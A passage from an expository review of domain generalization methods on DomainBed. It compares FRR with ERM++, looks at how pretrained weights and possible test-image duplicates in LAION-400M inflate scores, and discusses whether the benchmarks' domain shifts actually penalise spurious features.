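Two variants of FRR-L give some indication of how much the penalty itself matters. Addepalli and colleagues first replaced the linear map that rebuilds the representation with a two-layer network. Accuracy was still 6.4 points above ERM on TerraIncognita, but 0.9 points below ERM on both PACS and OfficeHome. When they instead tied the map to the head's own weights, the gain on TerraIncognita was only 3.3 points. The form of the penalty seems to affect the result, but the two-layer version kept most of FRR-L's gain on TerraIncognita despite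 lowering accuracy on the other two datasets.

### A stronger version of standard training

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) shows how far standard training can go without a new penalty. It trains until accuracy on validation images from the training domains stops improving, for up to four times DomainBed's number of steps, then trains again on the training and validation images combined. It also fits the new head before changing the backbone, averages the weights over training, and starts from better pretrained weights.

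With a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the five datasets, one point more than SWAD with FRR. But ERM++ started from ImageNet weights trained with AugMix, a method that makes predictions consistent when images are altered, while FRR started from the standard ImageNet weights. With the standard weights, Teterwak and colleagues report 67.6% for ERM++ in one table and 66.6% in another, about the same as FRR.

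The averages are similar, but the gaps vary widely between datasets. Taking the higher figure, ERM++ with standard weights beat SWAD with FRR by 2.3 points on OfficeHome and 2.4 on DomainNet, but was 4.0 points worse on TerraIncognita. ERM++ also had the advantage of training on the validation images, which added 1.2 points to its average in the version with AugMix weights.

The gain on TerraIncognita is harder to dismiss. ERM with both FRR stages reached 54.1%, slightly more than the 53.4% that Teterwak and colleagues obtained by combining ERM++ with MIRO. Theirs was the best ResNet-50 result on this dataset in their main comparison, so longer training and weight averaging do not obviously explain FRR's strong result.

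Methods tend to add less when the baseline is stronger. MIRO improved ERM's average by 1.7 points but ERM++'s by only 0.5. FRR's gain similarly fell from 3.4 points over ERM to 0.9 over SWAD, and might be smaller still over ERM++.

### What pretraining contributes

The choice of pretrained weights can matter more than any of these methods. Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s from four sets of ImageNet weights and got DomainBed averages from 62.3% to 68.4%, a larger spread than FRR's gain over ERM. The weights with the lowest DomainBed average had higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard weights (80.4% versus 76.1%).

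Newer backbones raise scores much further. ERM++ averaged 65.3% with a vision transformer (ViT-B) pretrained on ImageNet, and 78.6% with the same architecture and weights from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Neither figure is directly comparable with FRR's results, since both the architecture and the pretraining differ.

Some of this improvement may come from having already seen similar images, or even the same ones. Teterwak and colleagues searched for DomainBed images in LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web that they used as a stand-in for the data behind large pretrained networks. They took 200 images from each dataset and inspected the closest matches by eye. The table gives the share with near-exact duplicates, along with the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, before and after fine-tuning with ERM++:

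| Dataset | Duplicates in LAION-400M | CLIP without fine-tuning | CLIP after ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| OfficeHome | 8% | 82.3% | 85.9% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 0% | 23.1% | 59.5% |

Fine-tuning on the training domains of PACS added almost nothing, so a high score on PACS reflects what CLIP had already learned. CLIP also did well on VLCS, where the search found no duplicates, so duplicates are not the only reason for its high scores. Pretrained networks can also do well on unfamiliar data. DINOv2 weights gave 67.4% on TerraIncognita after fine-tuning, and they also beat CLIP weights on satellite images and tissue slides that differ from most web images.

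Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training sets may include the domains meant for testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain without explicitly addressing pretrained weights.

The problem also affects ResNet-50 to some extent, since it is pretrained on over a million ImageNet photographs. When photographs are the test domain in PACS, the network is then trained on art, cartoons and sketches, but photographs are hardly new to it. One of the ERM runs that Addepalli and colleagues list scored 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches.

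### Whether the shifts penalise spurious features

Addepalli and colleagues did not count copies of features on any of these datasets, so the DomainBed gains do not directly test the replication account. The gains would support it indirectly only if they came from weakening a simple feature that misleads the network in the test domain, and DomainBed may contain few such features.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. In PACS, photographs, cartoons and sketches all show the same seven classes, so knowing the drawing style barely helps to predict the class. A network that fails on sketches may lack features that work for them. DomainNet's quick drawings are an extreme case, where SWAD reaches 16.1% accuracy and SWAD with FRR reaches 14.8%. Reweighting colour and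 shape would not help if the backbone cannot recognise the shapes in such drawings.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They observe that ERM often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, and that networks that are more accurate on data like the training data are generally more accurate on shifted data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If networks gained accuracy in training by relying on features that mislead them on shifted data, one would expect the opposite pattern, at least among networks that differ in how much they use those features.

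They conclude that these benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to, because relying on spurious features does not hurt accuracy after the shift. By their criterion, a test split (the choice of which domain to hold out) is suitable only if a network that relies on the spurious feature does worse there. If accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it have a strong positive correlation, the split may be unsuitable.

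Coloured MNIST shows why the choice of test domain matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version with three domains, in which colour usually matches the label in two but not in the third, where standard methods do badly. A network that relies on colour can still do well when either of the first two is held out, so only a test on the third domain exposes that reliance. DomainBed averages all three results, so its score includes two tests that are unsuitable for detecting reliance on colour.

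The rule for choosing hyperparameters can also hide differences between methods. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's Coloured MNIST results, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% when validation images came from the training domains. With validation images from the test domain, ERM reached 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. Validating on the training domains, which is the usual rule, favours networks that rely on colour, since colour helps on those images. It could also rule out an FRR penalty that improves accuracy under shift but slightly lowers it on the training domains. Addepalli and colleagues did not report results on DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST.

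Accuracy on the line has exceptions among DomainBed's natural images. On PACS, Cha and colleagues found that CutMix, which trains on images with patches from other images pasted in, raised accuracy on the training domains by 1.0 point but lowered it on held-out domains by 1.5 points. But all the methods in that comparison scored between 96.6% and 97.7% on the training domains, a range too narrow to show the general trend.

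A strong positive trend can also coexist with harmful spurious features. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that pooling different kinds of test examples can produce such a trend. In widely used benchmarks, their method, OODSelect, found groups of related test images on which accuracy on the line breaks down. A method that corrects reliance on spurious features might therefore help considerably on some images while barely changing the average, or improve the average without helping on them.

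FRR most plausibly reduced reliance on spurious features in TerraIncognita. Each camera has a fixed location, so the background is a spurious feature if one species appears mostly at one camera. To test this, researchers could paste the animals onto backgrounds from other cameras and check whether predictions change less with FRR than without it. Counting the units that respond to the background and those that respond to the animal would show whether copies of features were responsible for any reduction.
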